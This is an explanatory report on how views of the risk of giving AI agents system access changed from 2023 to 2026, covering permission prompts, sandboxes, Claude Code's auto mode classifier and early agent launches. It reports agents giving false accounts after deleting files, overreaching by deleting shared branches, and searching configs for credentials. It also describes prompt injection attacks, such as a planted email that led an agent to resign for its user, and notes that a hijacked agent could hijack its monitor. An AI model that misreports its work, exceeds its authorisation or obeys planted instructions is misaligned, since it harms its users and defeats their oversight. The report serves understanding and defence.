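# How the perceived risk of giving AI agents system access changed after deployment, 2023 to 2026

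## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to a system?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text. An agent asked about a messy folder can run the command that empties it, whereas a chatbot can only give advice. Software developers adopted agents early, and Zhong, Liao and colleagues reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor had millions of users. Other agents operate web browsers or make purchases. Most consumers were further behind. *Agentic AI and consumers*, a British regulator's analysis from March 2026, described most consumer AI as a tool that supported decisions but left users to act on them.

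Giving an AI agent system access means letting it run commands or act on someone's files, browser sessions, accounts or money. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much access to give it, and that decision depends on how dangerous they think the access is. This perceived risk can rise or fall even if the actual danger stays the same.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "clean up my project folder" into a coding agent. The model only receives and returns text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including reading and changing the files in the folder. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

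*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or editing a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the text back. This repeats until the model returns a message and no tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

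For the messy folder, the first tool call would probably be a command that lists the files. Claude Code normally runs harmless-looking commands like that without asking. The next call might delete a directory of old builds. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that allows it, and applies the first one it finds. If no rule covers the deletion and the user has chosen to approve actions by hand, the harness stops and shows a permission prompt, a message asking the user to allow or refuse this one tool call. The prompt displays the command and a short description. The user can answer yes, no, or yes with no more questions about commands of this form. For a shell command, that last answer saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. Wang, Li and Tian (2026),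 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during the run in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

Typing "but keep my photos" into the request is a much weaker protection than a rule, because it influences what the model produces without changing what the harness will carry out. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 38 of them, the model had ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text because the harness shortens long sessions to make them fit.

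Rules can be bypassed because they match the wording of a command, and many wordings have the same effect. A rule against the usual delete command, `rm`, does not stop a short Python script that deletes the same files. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The permission prompt has a similar weakness because it shows a command, not its consequences. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

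A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, however it phrases the command. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. In the usual setup for local work, Codex can edit files inside the project but must ask to go beyond it. That would protect the developer's tax returns from a bad clean-up, but not the project itself, which the agent must be able to reach to do any work. Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate jobs, such as test suites that need files elsewhere, and the harness may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push people to switch the sandbox off altogether.

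When the loop ends, the developer reads a closing message, which is also text generated by the model, so it can be wrong. One agent in the collection wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened and another 11% gave a false account of the incident.

### What can be lost, and what comes back

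Access to files and commands is the broadest of the common arrangements. A coding agent on a laptop can in principle run anything the laptop's owner could run from the command line, though rules and sandboxes may limit this. It can overwrite or delete work, or leak a password. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can easily undo those edits by rewinding. But the snapshots cover only changes made with the editing tool. Rewinding generally will not restore a directory the agent deleted with a shell command, and no snapshot covers a database on a remote server.

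Among the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how repairable the harm was, it was easy to repair in 31%, took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, in 29%, and was at least partly permanent in 40%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project folder. These percentages cover only published cases, which are very likely the worse ones, and don't show how many sessions ended without trouble.

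A browser agent may have fewer commands and yet reach more of a person's life, because the browser is already logged in to their accounts. OpenAI's Atlas is a browser with an agent mode that views pages, clicks and types as the user would. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a hijacked agent could forward a sensitive email, send money, or edit or delete files in the cloud. A cloud service may keep old versions of a file, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the main protection has to come before the agent acts. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out where the task allows it and to read requests for confirmation carefully.

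Whether a consumer can recover money lost through an agent's payment depends mostly on the law. American rules limit what a consumer owes for unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The federal definition of an unauthorised electronic transfer (eCFR) excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, applies this rule to software. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials to pay, the law presumes the transfer is authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Someone whose agent buys the wrong flight with a debit card may therefore have no claim under the cap. With a credit card,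 the consumer can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If a fraudster deceives the agent, the payment may remain legally authorised even though the consumer exercised no real judgment about it, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

One kind of access can lead to another. A laptop's files often include passwords and the tokens that programs use to log in, and leaks of such secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A user who grants an agent access to a folder may therefore also give it access to accounts whose credentials are stored there.

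### Mistakes, overreach and planted instructions

An agent can do damage by mistake, when its action has an effect that the task did not call for. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). On the command line, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, where most people keep their documents. The agent did not quote the tilde, so it deleted the home directory.

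Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or would have approved. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of overreach, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may well have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command worked as written, but the agent didn't have permission to run it. There is no sharp line between overreach and honest mistakes, and this case could also be classed as a misreading of a vague request. The distinction still matters for prevention, because backups and quoting rules help with mistakes like the tilde one, while catching overreach requires knowing what the user authorised, which no sandbox can determine.

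Prompt injection lets an outsider direct an agent by planting text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and then obeys as if it were an instruction. The weakness comes from the loop, in which the harness puts the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email into the same stream of text. OpenAI demonstrated this with an attack that its automated testing had found. The attacker placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams.

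(Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. When it described auto mode, a setting in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.)

Of the 290 reports, 130 involved a wrong action by the model and only 21 a prompt injection. These counts are weak evidence that injection is the lesser worry, because users are more likely to notice a missing folder than stolen credentials. The cases that affected users never noticed typically involved silent credential theft, and security researchers reported them. The programmer Simon Willison, who also distinguishes accidents from attacks, worries more about attacks. Apart from severity, a good reason to do so is that attacks are harder to predict from past use. A long run of uneventful sessions is real evidence about accidents, since they happen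 at some rate whether or not anyone is trying to cause them, but a year with few attacks may only mean that few attackers have found it worthwhile to try.

### How to tell what people think of the risk

The obvious method is to survey people, which measures stated risk. But respondents have nothing at stake in their answers, and the questions are usually vague. "Do you trust AI agents?" may make one person think of a wrong line of code and another think of an empty bank account.

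The settings people choose are stronger evidence than what they say, but perceived risk is not the only thing that shapes those choices. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on a setting that lets actions run without individual approval, often called "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues say these users were avoiding hundreds of prompts in a session. A permission prompt is worth the interruption only if the person reading it would catch a problem, and after the fiftieth prompt many would not. This loss of attention from answering many similar prompts is called approval fatigue. A developer who has stopped reading the prompts loses almost no protection by switching them off, however dangerous they believe the agent to be. The same person can therefore say in a survey that they distrust agents and then let one run unattended, without contradicting themselves.

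A user who approves an agent's action may not have reviewed it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, a rate that would be expected if nearly all the proposed actions were fine, but also if users approved prompts without reading them.

A setting also does not always do what its label suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". So a cautious setting may show what the user wanted but not what the agent did.

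Vendors reveal their judgment of risk through warnings and defaults, the settings that a product ships with. The two can disagree within one company. OpenAI published its warning about prompt injection while offering the browser agent to the public. Anthropic gave the option that skips all approval prompts a name beginning with "dangerously", then announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that most of its paid plans would start without routine prompts. A default is a greater commitment than a warning, which takes little effort and offers the vendor some cover if things go wrong. The vendor takes the blame for a default, though it also gains when people use the product more. It also matters what the vendor compared the default with. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", who may be too tired to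 review them carefully.

Company bans are the least precise measure of perceived risk. An employer is responsible for customers' data and for contracts, so it may forbid an agent that its own engineers would happily use at home, and the ban can stay in force long after anyone last reviewed the reason for it. Restrictions can also distort the other measures. Claude Code lets administrators disable both auto mode and the mode that skips permission prompts, so an employee's cautious settings may reflect only company policy.

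If permission prompts disappear, defaults loosen and people hand over more of their accounts, they may have learned from experience and tests that agents were safer than they had feared. Or they may have got used to a danger that had not gone away, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. Confidence would rise in either case, but the timing might show which explanation is right. People who were learning should relax after measured failure rates fall or after undo and sandboxes improve, sooner for file edits than for a logged-in browser, and become more cautious again when a test goes badly. People who were only getting used to the danger would relax a little with every uneventful week, whatever the tests found.

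## What did people fear before agents were in wide use?

At the start of 2023, ChatGPT was about a month old and could only write text. Over the next two years, developers connected language models to web pages, to programs that run code, and finally to a mouse and keyboard. At each step, people wrote about what could go wrong. Some feared accidents, some feared attackers, and some feared that agents would escape human control, and these fears called for different precautions.

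### The first tools, spring 2023

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI began to offer plugins, tools that let ChatGPT look things up, run calculations or use the services of companies such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), that connecting models to tools brought "significant new risks". It warned that the model might take harmful or unintended actions and that fraudsters might become more capable. OpenAI's red team, testers who attack a product before its release to find its weaknesses, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injections, send spam and fraudulent emails, and bypass safety restrictions.

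OpenAI tightly restricted the two plugins it hosted. The browsing plugin could only send GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could read a shop's catalogue but not submit an order form. Code Interpreter ran the model's Python code in a sandbox with temporary storage and no internet connection, so a bad command could damage the user's uploaded copy of a spreadsheet but not the original. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful and called this "the right initial tradeoff".

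Other companies' plugins let ChatGPT do more, such as order food, but the controls on them were weaker. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins* described OpenAI's restrictions on these plugins as modest and its review process as "frail". Analytics India Magazine's *ChatGPT Plugins, Next Big Disaster in the Making* called them "a huge security risk", while TechCrunch left open whether the safeguards would be enough. OpenAI released the plugins gradually in response, starting with a small number of developers and paying users.

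Fears about ChatGPT plugins were barely tested in 2023, because demand for the plugins was weak. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison (2023) reported a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that they had not met a real demand. Willison used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but had not found any third-party plugins he wanted to keep using. Even if the plugins had caused no harm that year, that would have been weak evidence that they were safe.

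Auto-GPT, an open-source program that appeared the same spring, took the opposite approach. It ran on the user's own computer and repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to pursue a goal. Its developers wrote that it could develop and manage businesses "to increase net worth". A forum post titled *Auto GPT open sourced disaster* quoted this description and the program's safety warning. The poster had evidently wondered whether spreading the news was dangerous, and decided that it no longer mattered because Auto-GPT was already widely covered on YouTube.

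By default, a user of Auto-GPT had to approve each action by typing `y`. Typing `y -N` approved the next N actions, and a "continuous mode" removed the need for approval. Auto-GPT's developers marked that mode with a skull in the documentation and called it "potentially dangerous" because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise. They also made users assume the risks of using Auto-GPT, including data loss and system failure.

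The skull did not deter everyone. *Known use cases of continuous mode*, Packt's excerpt from an Auto-GPT handbook, favors running Auto-GPT continuously, as an assistant that only reports back or asks when it needs something. This is one enthusiast's view, but it suggests that some people wanted fewer interruptions from the beginning, long before hundreds of prompts from coding agents became a common complaint.

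### Instructions hidden in ordinary pages

Before 2023, people mostly thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot by typing text meant to get round its rules. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues first posted *Not what you've signed up for*, which showed that an outsider could do it remotely by leaving instructions where the model would later read them. They named this method indirect prompt injection.

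One of the researchers' targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers placed instructions in a part of a test page that browsers do not display. In one test, the hidden text instructed the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion but did not specify how. The chatbot made small talk about work with a researcher posing as a journalist. Once it had a name, it urged the researcher to follow a link that would have sent the name to the attacker.

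Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications that resembled later agents. In one, an email assistant followed instructions in an incoming message to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, so the message could spread like a computer worm. Another assistant copied planted instructions into its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it began following the instructions again.

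These were demonstrations, and the researchers did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. The mock assistants worked with prepared content and had no access to real accounts. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, was much less effective in larger programs. But the attacks needed very little skill. Many worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this.

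Greshake and colleagues considered the possible defences and found a weakness in each. Training a model to resist known tricks meant training it again for every new one. A filter could remove instructions from incoming text, but a simple filter might miss disguised instructions, and one advanced enough to interpret them might follow them. A supervising model that never read the incoming text could catch some scams but would probably miss a false summary. They found it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution". They did not expect users to catch the remaining attacks either, since nobody can watch every small step that such a system takes.

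Their work is also relevant to OpenAI's read-only rule for browsing. Fetching a page can be enough to leak information, because the address the model requests can contain the stolen text. OpenAI had written that the rule reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

Because nothing fully prevented prompt injection, the practical advice was to limit what a hijacked model could reach. By October 2024 Anthropic had trained its models to resist prompt injection, but it still told developers to restrict the data and websites the models could access (quoted in Willison, 2024).

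### Small errors and hurried approvals

Many of the accidents people feared were mundane. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Long tasks make such failures more likely because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Testing each type of step separately does not show whether the agent can combine them. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. They thought this difficulty might slow the arrival of agents, as it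 had slowed self-driving cars.

In the meantime, OpenAI's researchers wanted a person to approve the most serious actions, such as a large payment that cannot be reversed. A log that the user could check afterwards might be enough for actions that are easier to undo. The researchers recognized that a user with many actions to approve would hurry, and asked whether minimum review times might stop approvals from turning into a "rubber stamp". Their 2023 warning about approval fatigue came before vendors encountered the problem.

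Shavit and colleagues also considered having a second AI system check the agent's actions, the idea behind the auto mode that Anthropic later built. This monitor could keep up with an agent that worked too fast for a person to follow, but it would add to the cost of running the agent. A planted instruction that hijacked the agent might also hijack the monitor when the monitor read it. They wrote that none of their paper's seven practices covered hijacking and that they expected it to need new ones.

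They were more pessimistic about competition. If one software company lets agents write code without supervision and ships features faster, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if each would prefer to wait. Adoption could then spread without new evidence that the agents are safe, and an agent that succeeds on average can still fail in rare cases that matter.

### The fear of losing control

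*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) called a system more agentic the more it worked out for itself how to reach a goal, acted on the world with no person in between, pursued a measurable objective and planned over long periods. The paper described harms that were mostly slow and spread across society. People might hand over decisions bit by bit until nobody understood how they were governed, or the companies that built the systems might gather even more power.

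Chan and colleagues also expected harms that nobody had yet identified. A system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners had learned to earn points by circling forever instead of finishing the race. A similar shortcut in finance or health care could do great damage. They acknowledged that the evidence that agents might seek power was thinner. They cited experiments in which more training made language models more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding being switched off, but warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

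Chan and colleagues wrote that finding no harm in a small trial does not show that a system is safe, though finding harm is a good reason to investigate. They doubted that companies would hold themselves to this standard. One objection was that unreliable agents would not sell. Chan and colleagues replied that hype and investment outweighed the deterrent effect of failures, and predicted that the remaining barriers would be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy".

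*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, called for a limit on autonomy that developers would not exceed. It ranked systems on five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes new code and runs it. The paper argued that risks to people grow as they hand over control, and that at the highest level developers can no longer foresee every breach, because the agent can write code they never planned for. It also warned that connections between systems are dangerous, since an agent linked to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account. It noted that technology companies had so far held back from releasing agents that buy things autonomously.

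How much this argument would forbid depends on how the paper defines full autonomy. Its table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would seem to include Code Interpreter. Its introduction, however, defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox is such a constraint. That definition is easier to defend. It would allow a coding agent that works within firm limits but forbid one that could remove them.

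Mitchell and colleagues based their case against full autonomy on a review of research, product marketing and news reports. They did not count how often agents at each level of autonomy had done harm. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they also described agents as becoming more helpful as autonomy rises. They argued more persuasively that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. If so, an agent that improves from poor to fairly good could become more dangerous to a user who stops checking its work.

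The companies gave less weight to runaway autonomy when they released products. Shavit and colleagues did discuss agents that resist being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere, and asked how realistic this was in the near term. But when Anthropic released its computer-using model, it wrote in *Developing a computer use model* that its main concerns were "present-day harms rather than future ones". Three months later OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for its browser agent, rated the risk from model autonomy as low. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce the skill while models were still too weak for a catastrophe, so that it could learn to deal with problems before the stakes rose. That is a sensible reason to start early, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

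### The first agents with a mouse and keyboard

In October 2024, Anthropic released a public test of computer use, which let its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at screenshots, move the cursor and type. Engadget's *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* (2024) carried the line "What could go wrong?" under its headline. The model was not very good at using a computer. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its kind and 70–75% for people. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

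Anthropic's instructions for developers, *Computer use (beta)*, advised them to run Claude on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one) or in a similar container with minimal privileges. Developers were also advised to keep login details and other sensitive data away from Claude, let it visit only approved websites, and have a person confirm payments, agreements to terms of service and even the acceptance of cookies. Anthropic acknowledged that it gave much of this advice because Claude would sometimes follow commands it found on a web page even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

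Nearly all of these precautions were advice. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to supply the computer, whereas OpenAI supplied the sandbox for Code Interpreter. A developer in a hurry could therefore connect Claude to an ordinary laptop that held passwords. Anthropic itself limited a few activities, mainly creating accounts and posting on social media. With an American election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from registering web domains and using government websites.

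OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was a browser agent for ordinary users, who could hardly be expected to set up a virtual machine, so OpenAI built the precautions into the product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent prompted the user to take over when a site wanted a password or payment details, and it took no screenshots while the user typed. OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those about job applications. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reported that it required closer supervision on email sites.

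*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's internal instructions, which another researcher had extracted. The agent had to ask the user before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, messages and moving files. It was not to ask about intermediate steps, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. This rule is sensible because it interrupts the user only when a mistake could have serious consequences.

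Users took over from Operator to type their passwords in private, but by default it kept cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a site, from one session to the next. Willison was nervous about this because people could easily forget to erase them. If they forgot, the agent could still act inside the account without ever having seen the password.

The checks were also tiresome. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's safeguards cut the rate of mistakes in the company's tests by about 90%, but said users would probably spend longer supervising the agent than doing the job themselves. One safeguard was to ask the user, so some of that improvement may depend on users reading the question. Futurism quoted an early user who found Operator "simply too slow". OpenAI also expected new prompt injections and called defending against them "an ongoing challenge", in a passage of the system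 card that Willison quoted.

The table lists the early precautions and the fears behind them. A more accurate model would weaken the case for the precautions that guard against mistakes. It would do much less to justify giving an agent passwords, because Anthropic's stated reason for withholding them was to prevent theft.

| Launch | Blocked or off by default | Warned against, or needed the user | Main fears |
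|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Submitting web forms with the browsing plugin; internet access for Code Interpreter | Prompt injection, fraudulent email, unintended actions | Accidents, attackers |
| Auto-GPT, spring 2023 | Running without approval | Continuous mode; data loss and system failure | Accidents, runaway autonomy |
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Limits on creating accounts and posting on social media | Sensitive data and logins; unrestricted web access; use outside an isolated machine; unconfirmed payments | Accidents, attackers |
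| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | Banking transactions; high-stakes decisions | User typed passwords and payment details, and confirmed orders, emails and deletions | Accidents, attackers |

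## How did the default permissions of coding agents change?

Auto-GPT's developers had made approval of each action the default in 2023, and the coding agents of early 2025 began with similar defaults. Anthropic's Claude Code appeared as a preview in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. All three run from the command line, and at launch each asked before changing a file or running a command that might have side effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

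### Ways around the prompt

Vendors also gave users ways to answer fewer permission prompts. The mildest was an allow-list, a set of commands the harness runs without asking. Users could write the list by hand or add to it by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. Rules created from a prompt can be much broader than the action being approved. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asks to change one word in one file. The user could approve the change and also tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any text file the agent can access.

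Other settings covered whole categories of action. Codex CLI launched with a mode that let the agent edit files without asking and a "full auto" mode that also let it run commands in a sandbox with no network access. Gemini CLI had a `--yolo` flag that approved every action. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, called its version YOLO mode and later renamed it auto-run. Claude Code had `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and a milder mode for accepting edits, which also lets the agent delete files inside the project folder.

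If a user loosens a setting for one task, it can stay loose for the next. In one case that Zhong and colleagues studied, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Sandboxes also reduced permission prompts, by limiting what a command could reach and then letting it run. In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code, and Cursor began to sandbox commands on Macs. Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Skipping permissions took no upkeep but gave no protection, so the company wanted an option between the two.

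### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, handles most of the approvals that users used to give. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes the order of the checks as of September 2026.

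In auto mode, the harness first applies the developer's own rules to each tool call, as it does when the developer approves actions by hand. However, it suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits any Python script, because that rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The harness restores suspended rules when the developer leaves auto mode.

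If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Anthropic trusts edits there because developers can inspect them afterwards with version control, which records changes and can reverse them. The harness makes an exception for a few protected files, such as those that hold Claude's own configuration. It also asks the user the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the folder.

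Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and a file of standing instructions for the project. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. Withholding the results partly addresses the worry Shavit and colleagues had in 2023 that an instruction which hijacks an agent might also hijack its monitor. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds planted instructions.

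Withholding the results also leaves the classifier without information it sometimes needs. Suppose the agent looks up the name of a folder, stores it in a variable and then issues `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes that folder. The classifier cannot determine from the command alone which folder would be deleted. Since version 2.1.205, it has blocked such commands until the agent writes out the path or the user names it.

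According to Anthropic's description in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and Anthropic tuned it to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action at greater length in the second stage. This allows many harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked, but it also lets through a few more that are dangerous.

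At each stage the classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. The default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If a user asks the agent to "clean up my project folder", the classifier might block a command to delete a directory of old builds, because the user didn't mention that directory. "Delete the old builds" would authorise the deletion much more clearly.

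Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code to the shared server, even those the default rules would allow. But it has to find that instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can drop out of a long session, as some did in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

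When the classifier blocks an action, the task continues. The harness reports the refusal to the agent, which usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Since version 2.1.208, the refusal in most sessions has read only "Blocked by classifier", which gives the agent little information. The user gets a notification and can retry the action with manual approval.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Some runs have no user to ask, such as when a script starts the agent overnight. In March, the harness ended such a run when it reached the limit, but by September it refused the action and let the agent continue. This is convenient for long jobs, but it removed a stopping point from the sessions where the classifier had blocked the most actions.

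Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The classifier reviews the assignment before a subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally the full record of what it did. Reviewing the assignment matters because a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never authorised would otherwise look authorised to the subagent.

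### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip permissions altogether. The company wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Less than five months later, on 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, including for careful reviewers. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

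Anthropic gave several reasons. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many no longer read them. The company's tests, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, had found auto mode at least as safe as manual review. Auto mode also let agents work longer without interruption. Business customers' developers who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the developers who turned on auto mode may already have been the heaviest users. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra processing that the classifier needs.

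The announcement still advised developers to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. The documentation adds that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Developers now have to recognise that a task is risky and switch to manual mode to get the prompts they used to get by default. The classifier's default rules give some protection when developers miss a risk, because they block production deployments unless the user has clearly authorised them.

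In August Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, and for people who reach Claude through its API or another company's cloud service, so that administrators could review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for them within a month. On 23 September the documentation still listed manual approval as the Enterprise starting mode. Claude Code version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, and dropped the earlier restriction to certain plans, according to the December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That version of Claude Code was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described its new default. By November, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described auto mode as the default on every Claude Code plan. Administrators can still choose another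 starting mode.

On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The change would reach people who may never have used a command line. Anthropic said that it had used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data applied specifically to Claude Code, so the case for the new default was better documented for programmers than for other users.

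### Why a default matters more than an option

Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had moved all his work to auto mode in June and accepted responsibility for the result. He saw the August change to the default differently, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had by June 2026 either skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python script. The share with such hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

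Many developers change their settings, but 38% had neither skipped the checks nor clicked "don't ask again", and many of them probably kept whatever default the vendor chose. The figures predate the change, so they don't measure how many people went back to manual approval afterwards.

The new default in August also loosened checks for some developers and tightened them for others, depending on their earlier settings. Developers who had never touched the settings lost the chance to review shell commands one by one. Those who had allowed every Python script to run now had those scripts reviewed, because auto mode suspends that rule, which gave them more protection than they had chosen. Nothing changed for developers who had made skipping all checks their personal default, unless they accepted the offer to switch.

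Anthropic also steers users toward auto mode in smaller ways. Since version 2.1.247, the manual prompt for a shell command has included an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode. When an agent presents a plan, users can approve it and continue in auto mode. People who start in auto mode by default see only a notice with a link to the documentation, whereas the first time someone starts a session with all checks off, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

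### What the other vendors ship

In September 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a comparison of the default controls in six harnesses, based on incident reports up to March. Their entry for Claude Code describes manual mode, so it was out of date for most individual subscribers when the paper appeared. The file columns below cover only the harness's own tools for reading and editing files. Shell commands go through separate filters and, if the harness has one, a sandbox.

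| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (before August 2026) | Asks before writing | Asks | Optional |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writes | On, with a way out |
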